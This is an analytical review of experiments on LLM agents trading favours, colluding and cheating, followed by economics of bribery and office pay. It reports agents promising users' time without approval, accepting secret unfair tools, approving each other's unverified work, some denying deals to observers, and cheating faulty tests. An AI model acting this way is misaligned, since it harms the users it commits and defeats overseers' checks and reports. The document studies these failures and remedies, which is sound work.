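Some agents trade favours even when there is no salary. In the Hierarchical Game, Claude and Qwen agents offered deals when the manager's post was unpaid, though their prompt told them to maximise their own earnings. Agents also promised favours and accepted secret advantages in several other experiments without salaries, some of which did not tell them to act selfishly. There is much less evidence that agents abuse an office they already hold.

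### Favours at someone else's expense

In *Trilemma*, four employees of a simulated company have their personal agents staff two tasks: a software rollout with Bob, an engineer, and a review with Dan, a product manager. Each task needs a data scientist, and only Alice and Carol are available. Both are better prepared for the rollout, but neither will work with Bob, who has harassed them. Their agents learn this from private messages that they must keep confidential. Only one of the women can have the review, so their agents compete for it, although the agents receive no pay or score and nobody has told them to win.

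Of the 180 agents that represented Alice or Carol, 31 offered the other woman a favour, such as a review of her work or an unspecified "I owe you one". Claude Opus 5 did so in 11 of 20 cases and Qwen3.8-flash in 9 of 20, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The other six models together made offers in 11 of 120 cases. The employees would have had to keep these promises, but none had approved them. In one run, Carol's agent offered Alice access to meetings that Carol did not attend.

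A manager in the Hierarchical Game pays its supporters out of its own earnings, which limits what it can sensibly promise. A personal agent that promises its user's time gives up nothing of its own, so it has no reason to limit its promises unless it cares about the user's workload.

Most of the offers were not attempts to get something in return, though. Claude Opus 5 usually promised help "regardless of who ends up on the ticket". To study motives, the researchers read the private reasoning of Qwen3.8-flash in 60 runs, which contained 81 separate offers. In 23, the agent treated the favour as an incentive for the other side to give way, and one agent asked itself, "What can I offer?" Another 24 were consolation for whoever ended up with Bob, 20 were figures of speech the agent had given no thought to, and 9 were thanks. Fifty of these runs used a stricter confidentiality rule than the main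 experiment, which may have encouraged bargaining by making an honest explanation even harder to give.

The favours also achieved very little. The recipient mentioned an offer among its reasons for taking the rollout in only one run. Usually neither side gave way, and the seven open models filled both tasks in only 16 of 70 runs. A successful bribe would have helped the company, since someone would have taken the rollout, but it would have been worse for the woman who then had to work with Bob.

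### Corruption in simulated governments

S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, gave agents authority from the start. Each agent played a government institution, such as the treasury, the central bank or parliament, with its own goals and powers. A separate "game master" passed on their messages and decided the results of their actions. The paper mentions no salary for these offices.

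The researchers compared three structures. The "communist" one concentrated power in the executive, the "socialist" one had an elected parliament and a mixed economy, and the "us_federal" one separated the executive, the legislature and the courts. The researchers stress that their labels don't describe real countries.

The researchers split the transcripts into 28,112 segments, and another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged them. A run counted as *core corruption* if the judge found at least one sufficiently serious case of bribery, extortion, theft, fraud, bid-rigging, favouritism, conflict of interest or influence-peddling. The table gives the percentage of runs that met this test.

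| Model | Concentrated power | Elected parliament, mixed economy | Separated powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| GPT-5 mini | 75 | 30 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100 | 80 | 100 |

It is unclear how many of these cases involved an agent abusing its own unpaid office, so the rates may be less alarming than they look. One of the paper's examples of bribery is "Black market fuel syndicates bribe lower-level transport officers and divert shipments." Neither the syndicates nor the transport officers were agents in the simulation. Apparently, a run could count as corrupt if an agent merely described such a crime or tried to stop it. The appendix also mentions random "agent alignment draws", so the researchers may have assigned some agents a selfish disposition.

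People who checked 200 segments agreed with 82 percent of the judge's positive findings, and the judge had caught 74 percent of the corruption they saw. S P and Kumaraguru conclude that their corruption rates are slightly too low. That is plausible for the share of corrupt segments but doubtful for the share of corrupt runs, because each run contains roughly 150 segments. A run with several corrupt segments still counts as corrupt if the judge misses one of them, whereas a single false alarm can make a clean run count as corrupt.

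### Does structure matter more than the model?

In S P and Kumaraguru's results, core corruption varies more between models than between government structures, although they conclude that structure matters more, except for models that reach 100 percent everywhere. The rate ranges from 57 to 74 percent across the three structures when averaged over the six models, and from 23 to 100 percent across the models when averaged over the structures. Without the two largest Qwen models, which score at or near 100 percent, the range is still wider between models (23 to 80 percent) than between structures (40 to 61 percent).

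Structure made more difference than the choice of model in some narrower comparisons, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 against GPT-5 mini. But the two models did worst under different structures, Claude under separated powers and GPT-5 mini under concentrated power. Each figure also rests on only 8 to 12 runs, so Claude's 60 percent is compatible with a true rate of 26 to 88 percent, and its 10 percent with a true rate of up to 45 percent.

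Four of the six models had their lowest rate in the version with an elected parliament and a mixed economy, which is the best sign that structure matters. But that version differed from the others in its roles, economy and number of agents, so any of these could be the cause. The political labels probably don't explain the whole pattern, since S P and Kumaraguru report a similar one for GPT-5 mini with the labels removed, though they give no figures.

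The paper attributes the exception to capability, suggesting that a sufficiently capable model under weak constraints will be corrupt in any structure. But the larger 9B Qwen model scored lower than the 4B one in one structure and produced fewer runs with severe corruption in two of the three. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far more capable than any of these small Qwen models, had the lowest average score of all.

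S P and Kumaraguru planned to repeat the simulation without private messages and without transfers of money, but have not done so. Those runs would be the most useful ones for studying side deals. A sharp fall in corruption would be good evidence that agents need an opportunity to trade in private. If corruption stayed the same, the judge was probably picking up something other than secret deals.

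### Career hints made agents more careful

An agent with authority may also receive offers from others. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) tested whether the prospect of a better job would change an agent's judgement. The agent played a senior associate at an audit firm and estimated, for example, how much a manufacturer should set aside for unpaid bills. Someone then told it, without giving any new evidence, that the estimate was too high or too low.

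In some versions, that person also hinted at a reward. The partner in charge of the audit remarked that the agent was the front runner for promotion, or the client's finance chief mentioned a future vacancy and praised the agent's work. Wang tested eight models, some at several levels of reasoning, for a total of twelve settings.

The hints made agents less willing to change their estimates. Wang compared the hints with messages of similar length that contained an irrelevant remark, such as the date of a meeting. Agents that received a career hint moved less towards the challenger's view, and the difference was 5.8 percent of the gap between the client's figure and the one the audit team expected. They were also 41 percentage points more likely to refer the matter to a superior and 59 points more likely to mention a threat to their independence. One Claude Opus 5.5 agent wrote, "The remark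 about recruiting me is a self-interest threat to my independence".

This is good evidence against the idea that any personal benefit will corrupt an agent, but the hints did not say that the promotion or the job depended on a changed estimate, and an explicit offer might have a different effect. Both hints also praised the agent, which may partly explain the result, since an earlier "irrelevant" remark praising the agent's files had also made agents less willing to change their estimates. Compared with that remark, the hints reduced movement significantly in only four of the twelve settings. Praise is a less convincing explanation for the warnings and referrals.

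Agents were much more likely to recognise the client's hint of a job as a threat than the partner's hint of a promotion. No Claude Opus 5.5 agent called the promotion a threat, and almost no Claude Sonnet 5.5 agent did. Wang points out that the profession's code makes the same distinction, listing employment with a client as a threat but not promotion within the firm. The models may have learned this rule rather than a general suspicion of favours. That would be a problem in a group of agents, where a candidate for manager is more likely to offer a promotion, such as the reviewer's post, than a job with a client.

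The partner significantly shifted the average estimate in nine of the twelve settings by disagreeing, without offering anything in return. A manager agent might therefore get a favourable review just by asking for one. Authority wasn't the only reason, because a reviewer from another firm moved the estimates about as much as a colleague of equal rank did. The client's finance chief, who had a stake in the result, had much less influence in most settings. Wang concludes that agents defer to people who have nothing to gain. If agents see a salary as something to gain, they might defer less to a paid manager than to an unpaid one, but nobody has tested this.

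### Would an agent accept an unfair advantage?

The auditing agents could see that something was wrong because auditing has well-known rules. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) instead told agents that an advantage was unfair and then let them take it.

The agents played two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players bluff about their cards and challenge one another's claims. In Cleanup, they gather apples from an orchard that stops producing unless somebody cleans the river. An agent could accept a secret tool, either a private channel or exclusive strategic hints, but it worked only if the agent invited a partner who also agreed. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players.

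Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment accepted both tools at least 98 percent of the time. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused, but they often accepted the same tools when the offer didn't mention that they were unfair. Four newer models showed a similar pattern. The table gives the percentage of offers each model accepted.

| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, described as unfair | Hints, neutral wording |
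|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 58 | 0 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 100 | 28 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Agents accepted less often when the offer itself raised ethical concerns. The eight larger models in the main experiment accepted at most 16 percent of these offers, though three of the four smallest still accepted more than half. This should not reassure operators much, because an agent looking for an ally has no reason to call its own proposal unfair or unethical.

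A model's behaviour in one test also does not predict its behaviour in another very well. GPT-5.6 Sol, which never offered a favour in *Trilemma*, accepted the unfair hints in 68 percent of cases.

Accepting a tool isn't always a sign of bad character. The standard offer said the tool came from the game's designer, and a player in a bluffing game might reasonably take that as permission. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the mention of the designer, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel fell from 100 to 52 percent and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 100 percent to zero. Most of the other models accepted as often as before.

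Agents that formed an alliance used it against the others. Zeng and Rudzicz let four small open models keep playing with the tools, and in Liar's Bar the allies traded protection. About 74 percent of their secret messages contained a promise not to challenge an ally. They challenged 31 percent of the time with the secret channel, compared with 98 percent without it, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points a game. No agent held an office in this game, but the exchange resembles an agreement between a manager and a reviewer to overlook each other's mistakes.

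Each offer of unfair hints allowed only one invitation, so a single refusal could prevent an alliance. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer, but only 3 percent led to an alliance because it nearly always invited Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually invited GPT-4.1, and 97 percent of the offers it received led to an alliance. Zeng and Rudzicz infer that the safety of a group depends on which models are in it. But a candidate for manager that was refused could ask another agent.

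Agents may also deny such a deal afterwards. In a follow-up with the four newer models, some agents that accepted a neutrally worded offer then had to report whether they had accepted it. When an observer could see this report but not the record, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied accepting the offer, the two GPT models sometimes did, and Claude Opus 5 never did.

### Is a private channel enough?

Players in Liar's Bar can win only at one another's expense. Nakamura and colleagues instead used co-operative tasks, such as dividing up software jobs, in which the whole group shared one objective, and gave pairs of agents a secret channel. They use *regret* to mean how far the group falls short of its normal result on that objective.

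A second measure, *coalition advantage*, shows who benefits. The researchers calculated how many more points each agent could have earned by changing only its own choice, then subtracted the pair's average from the average for everyone else. If the others each missed out on 5 points and the pair on 2 each, the pair's coalition advantage is 3.

The secret channel increased the pair's advantage for 11 of the 19 models, which Nakamura and colleagues take as a sign that most models are inclined to collude. But if the channel had no effect and each model's result was equally likely to rise or fall, at least 11 would rise about a third of the time. The count leaves out the size of the changes, but on its own it is weak evidence. The groups' overall results also stayed fairly close to normal.

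One secret message that the paper presents as unprompted collusion reads more like teamwork. An agent claims a task that suits it, suggests that its partner take another, and adds, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!" Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra communication channel.

### What sets off the trades?

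Instructions have the clearest effect. When Nakamura and colleagues told the pair to maximise its combined reward, its advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models, which would happen by chance about 1 percent of the time. But removing a selfish instruction doesn't always help. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the unfair hints fell from 100 to 14 percent, but it still accepted the unfair channel every time. The eight open models accepted both tools as often as before. These agents could still read the scoring rules, so they may have inferred that they should try to win.

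Holding office seems to affect what a deal can achieve more than whether agents seek one. In a simulated hospital, Nakamura and colleagues instructed some agents to benefit themselves without reducing the group's total. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies did this well, with a regret of 0.02 to 0.08 for their own members, while coalitions of ordinary departments did worse, at 0.20 to 0.32. An operator who monitored only the hospital's overall result would have missed the successful coalitions. But these agents were following instructions, and neither this experiment nor the simulated governments compared the same agents with and without authority.

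Even agents instructed to collude were not reliably good at trading favours. Nakamura and colleagues had some of them do another agent a favour and then ask for something in return. This often helped the coalition, but in the worst case it multiplied the coalition's own regret by 2.77 because its members all went for the same task. Misleading advice that sounded helpful worked more consistently.

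Comparing these co-operative tasks with *Trilemma* shows the role of competition. Agents in both could talk privately, and nobody had told them to be selfish. A private channel alone produced little clear collusion when the agents shared an objective, but about one agent in six offered a favour in *Trilemma*, where their users wanted incompatible things. A common interest could also bring competitors together. In a version of *Trilemma* where Alice and Carol had already told each other about Bob, their agents often exchanged private messages. At least one message was supportive in 74 of 105 such runs, while in 26 the agents only pressed each other to take the rollout.

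The comparison is rough, since the tasks and models differed and most of the favours in *Trilemma* weren't bribes. Still, it suggests that agents start to bargain when they want something another agent can give up, even if it isn't a salary. An operator that stops paying its manager removes one thing to bargain for, but a manager that assigns the work can still offer other agents the tasks they want.

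## Does a corrupt arrangement end when the pay stops or a partner is replaced?

An operator that discovers a side deal can remove the incentive or replace one of the agents. Bribery experiments suggest that changing partners works quite well among people. But language-model agents that had learned to collude often continued after either change. They usually stopped only when they lost their memory of colluding or no longer needed the shortcut it offered.

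### Bribery among strangers

In 1998 the German government ordered regular rotation of officials in posts prone to corruption. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested the idea by having students play 30 rounds of a bribery game. A student playing a firm could offer a bribe of up to 9 talers, the game's currency, to a student playing an official. An official who accepted received three times the amount. The official then chose between an honest decision, which gave each of them 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 from each of the 16 other participants. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3 percent risk that both players would lose everything they had earned in the game.

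A selfish official would take the bribe and then decide honestly, so a firm should offer one only if it trusts the official to make the corrupt decision in return. When each firm kept the same official, firms offered 2.93 talers a round on average, and officials made the corrupt decision in 43.3 percent of rounds. When players got a random partner each round, the average offer fell to 1.65 talers, and officials made the corrupt decision in 14.3 percent of rounds.

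Rotation weakened trust on both sides. Officials who had received an offer returned the favour less often, and firms lost the chance to reward a helpful official next time. In fixed pairs, firms offered 3.43 talers more after a corrupt decision than after an honest one. Under rotation, the difference was 1.20 talers.

Later experiments found more consistent effects of staff rotation on officials than on firms. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020), officials in both countries returned fewer favours to strangers, but only the German firms offered significantly less. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020), just as many firms offered bribes under rotation, but officials accepted fewer.

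Abbink's experiment changed partners from the first round onward, so it shows that rotation can prevent corrupt relationships but doesn't test whether it breaks up existing ones. Evidence from real offices is thin and mixed, according to U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*. After Moldova's customs service rotated 80 percent of the staff at one office, it reported collecting more there in a week than in the previous month. In Serbia, corrupt networks quickly adapted to new border crossings. In Benin, customs officials paid bribes to get lucrative posts and then stepped up their corruption, partly to recover the cost.

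### Pricing programs that need their old partner

Collusion between programs can depend on keeping the same partner even more than it did among Abbink's students. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of simple pricing programs that learn by trial and error. On a scale from 0 for the competitive price to 1 for the monopoly price, the pairs averaged 0.669. The researchers then switched off learning and matched programs from different pairs, and the average fell to 0.134. Each program had adapted to one partner, and its responses were poorly suited to another. Earlier research found that programs that keep learning can rebuild some of the collusion, but need tens of thousands more rounds to do so.

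### Two agents that approve each other's work

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) asked whether collusion between language models is equally fragile. Two agents each checked a short program for bugs, exchanged messages and then approved or rejected each other's answer. A rule let an agent approve only on the basis of its partner's complete work record. Each record was at least 2,000 characters long, but a message could hold only 200, so an agent could obey the rule only by rejecting. However, an agent earned 10 points when its own verdict was correct and another 10 when its partner's was. Most of the answers were right, so approving usually earned more points.

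Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents approved. After a pair had colluded twice, Cahyono saved its history and resumed it under different conditions. The study used 15 histories from each of three models and 1,325 runs in all. The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents approved.

| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
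| None, reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| 10-point penalty for approving | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Same penalty, with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward was needed to start the collusion but not to keep it going. Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded. The nine DeepSeek and Gemini histories closest to a side deal had begun with an explicit agreement to approve each other's work, and all nine pairs colluded in every episode after learning that the reward had stopped.

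The penalty was a weak test because it never made collusion unprofitable. If both agents had done their work correctly and both approved, each earned 20 points and lost 10, for a net gain of 10. If both rejected, each earned nothing, and neither could gain by rejecting alone.

The effect of the announcement also depended on the task. In a small trial in which GPT-6 Luna agents searched databases instead of checking programs, collusion continued in 12 of 25 episodes when the pay stopped without an announcement, but in 1 of 25 when the stop was announced.

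### A new partner

Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a copy that had no memory of earlier episodes. After the reward stopped, the newcomer never approved unverified work, so the pair no longer colluded. The remaining agent still approved such work in 73 percent of its verdicts with GPT-6 Luna, 99 percent with DeepSeek and 56 percent with Gemini. Telling the GPT-6 Luna agents that they had a new partner made no difference.

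When the reward continued, newcomers learned to approve and collusion often returned. It returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6 Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always colluded, whether or not one agent remembered the past. Even when the newcomer was a different model, collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs.

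In the unrewarded runs, the agent that remained after its partner was replaced kept approving the new partner's work while the new partner rejected the work it submitted, so it was not trading favours. A firm in Abbink's game that got nothing for its bribes would have had good reason to stop paying.

### How much an agent has to forget

Wiping both memories ended the collusion in every history, but wiping only part of them often didn't. Cahyono separately removed the agents' past messages, their private reflections and the reasons they had given for their verdicts. DeepSeek colluded in at least 99 percent of episodes whichever was missing. Without its past messages, GPT-6 Luna stopped colluding, and Gemini's collusion rate fell to 45 percent. In the five Gemini histories that began with an explicit agreement, however, deleting the messages had almost no effect, perhaps because the agents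 had repeated the agreement elsewhere in their memory.

Memory can also change an agent's conduct even when the agent has no partner. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested a coding agent before and after it had built up a memory of strategies from earlier work. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent, although the underlying model was the same.

Training might also stop collusion from lasting. *PROVE* (2026) retrained agents against collusion in a similar task and found one collusive episode afterwards, in which an agent decided to "simply accept her task if she accepts mine". In the next episode, both agents went back to rejecting each other's tasks. One relapse is too little evidence to show how long the training's effect would last.

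### Belief or habit?

Cahyono's explanation is that the agents had learned to accept a summary as enough evidence, whatever the rule required. An agent would still hold that belief with a new partner. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) also found that agents take their standards from what they have seen. Agents that read a history in which each group favoured its own members went on to favour their own group, while agents that read a history of equal splits showed little or no favouritism.

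Cahyono tested a simpler explanation, that language models repeat whatever they have been doing. The test started from histories from before the collusion began, when agents had mostly rejected each other's work, and changed the rule to allow approval based on a summary. Agents acting from habit would have kept rejecting work, but 88 of the first 90 verdicts were approvals.

This shows that agents don't blindly repeat their last verdict, but the test is one-sided. The control notice told agents that they could now do something new, while the notice in the main experiment told them only that the reward had ended and the rule was unchanged. The audit message was more direct, since it named the violation, and it ended most of GPT-6 Luna's collusion but little of the other models'. The control is weakest for DeepSeek, whose agents had rejected only about twice on average before they began to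 collude, and so had hardly any habit to break.

Another trial limited what GPT-6 Luna agents could remember after the reward stopped. Agents that remembered only the last five episodes colluded in 24 percent of the first five episodes and in none of the next five, when they could remember only unrewarded episodes. Agents with their full history colluded in 72 percent of episodes throughout. Remembering the reward therefore seems to have mattered more than recent practice, though this trial used only five histories.

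### A rule nobody could follow

The impossible rule limits what the study can show about corruption. An agent that obeyed it had to reject work that was usually right, and the feedback after each episode marked that rejection as wrong. The agent had good reason to conclude that the summaries were reliable, and they were no less reliable after the reward ended. Cahyono accepts that the agents adapted reasonably at first and treats only the persistence of that behavior as a problem.

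The agents stopped colluding once they no longer needed the shortcut, without any penalty or monitor. When Cahyono lifted the message limit and planted faulty work, agents that had been colluding approved the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

Colluding agents also showed little loyalty to each other. In a trial with GPT-6 Luna, an auditor asked each agent whether it had received the complete record, and an honest "no" took 10 points from its partner. Colluding agents did not lie in any of their 60 answers. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for approval anyway, colluding agents approved wrong work in 2 of 27 cases.

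The remedy that worked best here would help only where agents trade favours to get around a requirement they can't meet, such as a reviewer's checklist that no piece of work can pass. It has no obvious equivalent for an office won by buying votes, because an agent that sells its vote could follow the rules.

### Rejected cheats still spread

Agents can also pick up misconduct from a record of what others did. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, about four fifths of them GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected, which the instructions forbade.

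Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when agents also saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents both permission and a method. A rejection removes the permission, but the method is still in the record, and any agent can run the test and see that it works.

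Seeing a method fail may discourage agents from copying it. In Han, Xiong and colleagues' *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), eight copies of a small Qwen model chose over three rounds whether to collude, and all saw the results. Agents gained from colluding only if enough of them joined. Collusion spread when two or four colluders were enough, but early failures deterred the agents when six or eight were needed.

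Vaid's agents carried cheating over to new problems mainly through their own memory. In the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted also cheated on a second problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent.

Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After reading a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether a cheat had been accepted, compared with 82 percent if it showed that the cheat had been accepted.

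Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. In networks of 256 GPT-5.6 Luna agents, cheating spread between neighbours on one problem, but on another all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

### Ending a term, replacing a manager, clearing memory

No study has yet tested these remedies on an office that an agent won with favours, so applying the results to one is inference. The Hierarchical Game had a version with a rotating manager, but Seyedin and colleagues didn't examine whether deals outlasted a change of manager.

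Whether a deal survives the end of a salary probably depends on how much the agents give up to maintain it. Cahyono's agents gave up nothing by approving work after the reward stopped. A manager in the Hierarchical Game that kept rewarding its supporters would lose tokens every round, so it would have a much stronger reason to stop. Managers give up little by offering lenient reviews and easy assignments, so agents might keep exchanging these long after the salary ends.

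Ending a manager's term changes less than replacing the agent. The former manager normally stays in the group as a worker and voter, and everyone still remembers the deal. If the office still pays, supporters that got rewards from the last manager can ask the next one for the same. Even if the agent is replaced, its supporters still remember the deal. The newcomers in Cahyono's study colluded only while the reward continued, which suggests that an operator should change the pay before bringing in a new manager.

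Voters may still be easier to discourage than Cahyono's agents. A voter that sells its vote expects something back, so it has no reason to continue if a new manager pays nothing. In that respect, vote-buying is closer to Abbink's bribery game, in which changing partners reduced bribery.

Clearing memory would have to cover every agent involved and any shared record they can read. If the incentive remained, the fix would be only temporary, as with the DeepSeek pairs that started colluding again. Clearing memory would also erase what agents had learned about their work and who does it well. An operator could instead keep the full record for audits and give the agents only the parts they need, such as each agent's past contributions.

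Regularly clearing the agents' memories could also prevent deals if the agents knew about it in advance. If the operator cleared all memories before each vote, no voter could punish a broken promise, so promises would be as worthless as they are in an election that everyone knows is the last. Voters also wouldn't know how well the manager had done the job unless the operator told them.

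## How should an office be paid and filled?

A high salary gives an office-holder more to lose if the operator catches it taking a bribe, but it also gives rivals more reason to campaign, flatter and buy votes. If the operator checks the office-holder often, it can deter bribery with a lower salary, which also gives rivals less reason to do these things. It can also fill the post by rotation or by lot, so that agents can't win it through favours. If the agents do vote, the counting rule affects how many votes a candidate has to buy, and a secret ballot makes it hard for the candidate to tell whether the agents it paid voted as agreed.

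Most of the evidence on how to pay and fill an office is about people rather than AI agents. The Hierarchical Game varied the manager's pay, but no manager could lose its post for misconduct, so the game didn't test whether a salary keeps a manager honest.

### A salary worth keeping

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed paying law enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that dismissal would cost them more than a bribe was worth. In *Economic Analysis of Corruption*, Aidt uses the example of a tax collector to work out how much more.

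Let $w$ be the manager's salary and $w_0$ what it would earn in its next best job. Somebody offers it a bribe $b$, and $p$ is the chance that the operator finds out and dismisses it. An honest manager earns $w$. A corrupt one keeps both the salary and the bribe if nobody notices, and otherwise loses both and falls back on $w_0$. Honesty pays at least as well if

$$w \ge (1-p)(w+b) + p\,w_0, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad w - w_0 \ge \frac{1-p}{p}\,b.$$

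The left side of the second condition is the salary premium. Suppose a worker offers the manager 4 tokens a term to overlook its free-riding. If the operator would catch the deal one time in five, the premium has to be at least 16 tokens. If it would catch the deal half the time, 4 tokens are enough. The manager in the earlier example had a salary of 25 tokens a term, of which 15 were rent, so its premium would be just too small at the lower detection rate.

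The timing of the salary matters too, because the condition assumes that a dismissed manager loses the whole premium. If the operator pays 16 tokens in five equal parts, a manager in its last round has only 3.2 left to lose. With a one-in-five risk of dismissal, losing 3.2 tokens deters only bribes of up to 0.8 tokens. The operator can avoid this problem by paying the whole premium at the end of the term.

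### The premium is also the prize

Candidates compete for whatever the post pays beyond their next best job, so the premium that keeps the winner honest is also what they fight over. By the contest formula, five candidates together spend 80 percent of it:

| Chance of catching a bribe of 4 tokens | Premium needed | Spent by five candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 28.8 |
| 20% | 16 | 12.8 |
| 50% | 4 | 3.2 |
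| 80% | 1 | 0.8 |

Better detection lowers both costs, while a higher salary with the same detection lowers neither. The higher salary also doesn't discourage vote-buying, because a candidate doesn't have the salary yet and dismissal would only return the candidate to where it started.

Suppose A can win by buying one vote for 5 tokens a term, and would otherwise be in a tie that it has a one-in-five chance of winning. Suppose also that the operator discovers bought elections as often as it discovers bribes. With a premium of 16 and a 20 percent risk of discovery, buying the vote earns A an average of 7.8 tokens after it pays the 5, while staying honest earns it 3.2. With a premium of 4 and a 50 percent risk, buying the vote loses A an average of 3 tokens, while staying honest earns it 0.8. Both combinations deter a sitting manager from taking the bribe equally well, but only the smaller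 premium with the higher risk of discovery also deters A from buying the vote.

Fines can replace part of the premium. If a corrupt manager also has to pay a fine equal to the bribe, the premium falls from 16 to 12 at the lower detection rate and from 4 to zero at the higher one. Aidt warns that premiums can increase the total paid in bribes even as they reduce the number of corrupt acts, because officials who stay corrupt may demand larger bribes to make up for the greater risk.

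### Can an operator pay the premium without creating a prize?

Becker and Stigler also proposed a solution to this problem. As Aidt describes it, an official pays a deposit on taking the job, receives the interest while in office, and gets a pension equal to the deposit on retiring. An official who takes a bribe loses the job and the pension. A manager that deposits 16 tokens and gets them back after an honest term has as much to lose as one with a premium of 16, but the post is worth no more than any other job, so nobody has a reason to fight for it.

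Employers rarely ask for such deposits, and Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) tried to explain why in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*. In theory, a firm that held large enough deposits could almost stop checking its staff. With a 1 percent chance of detection, a deposit of 396 tokens would cancel the expected gain from a bribe of 4 tokens. Yet real firms do a lot of checking. Under a fairly narrow definition, about 7 percent of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors in 1983.

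Lack of cash isn't a good enough explanation, since firms could at least take a deposit of whatever new employees have. An employer might also invent an offence to keep the deposit. Promising forfeited deposits to charity doesn't solve this, because the employer could still use the threat of forfeiture to demand longer hours or lower pay. Dickens and colleagues think the most likely reasons are that the law restricts penalty clauses in contracts and that harsh punishments hurt morale.

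Neither reason obviously applies to a group of AI agents whose tokens are entries in the operator's own records. The operator could give every agent a starting balance and take the manager's deposit from it. But if the operator wrongly convicts an honest manager 1 percent of the time, that manager loses about 4 tokens a term on average from a deposit of 396, and a sensible agent would want that much extra pay to take the job. The deposit also deters only agents that care about their balance, so it wouldn't stop one that approves faulty work because it wants to be agreeable.

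### What higher pay has done among people

Evidence from governments broadly fits the condition, including its dependence on detection. In *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) found that public hospitals in Buenos Aires paid 15 percent less for basic supplies during the first nine months of a crackdown in 1996 and 1997. Prices then rose but stayed 10 percent below their level before the crackdown. Higher wages made no difference when auditing was most intense, but they were associated with lower prices when auditing was moderate, which is where a premium should matter most.

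The research service GSDRC summarises a study by Van Rijckeghem and Weder that linked better civil-service pay to less corruption across countries. But getting rid of corruption through pay alone would have taken wages three to seven times those in manufacturing.

Salaries also affect who wants the job. A constitutional amendment of 2000 capped the pay of Brazil's town councillors, with the cap rising at set population thresholds, so towns of nearly the same size could pay different salaries. Ferraz and Finan (2009), in *Motivating Politicians*, used these jumps to separate the effect of pay from other differences between towns. An increase of one standard deviation in pay brought 0.7 more candidates per seat and raised the share with a high school degree by 7.4 percent. Better-paid councillors also submitted more bills and got more of them passed. Their towns had more schools and clinics,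 but households had no better access to water or sanitation.

Ferraz and Finan suggest that councillors worked harder partly because higher pay gave them more reason to seek re-election. A manager agent that faces re-election and cares about its salary could respond in the same way. Higher pay also improved the candidates, but this effect is less likely to carry over to agents. A higher salary can persuade a Brazilian lawyer to give up other work and stand for the council, but an agent has no other career to give up, and the operator decides which models are in the group.

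### Selling the post

Someone may sell a post that is worth having. In *Jobs for Sale*, Weaver (2021) studied a health bureaucracy in a developing country where the people hired had paid bribes averaging 17 months' salary. On measurable quality, they were about as good as the people a merit-based process would have chosen. According to the Center for Global Development's summary of an earlier version of the study, the jobs were allocated much as in a sealed-bid auction where only the winner pays. The people hired were 4.3 to 8.7 percentage points closer to the best possible selection than those a knowledge test would have picked.

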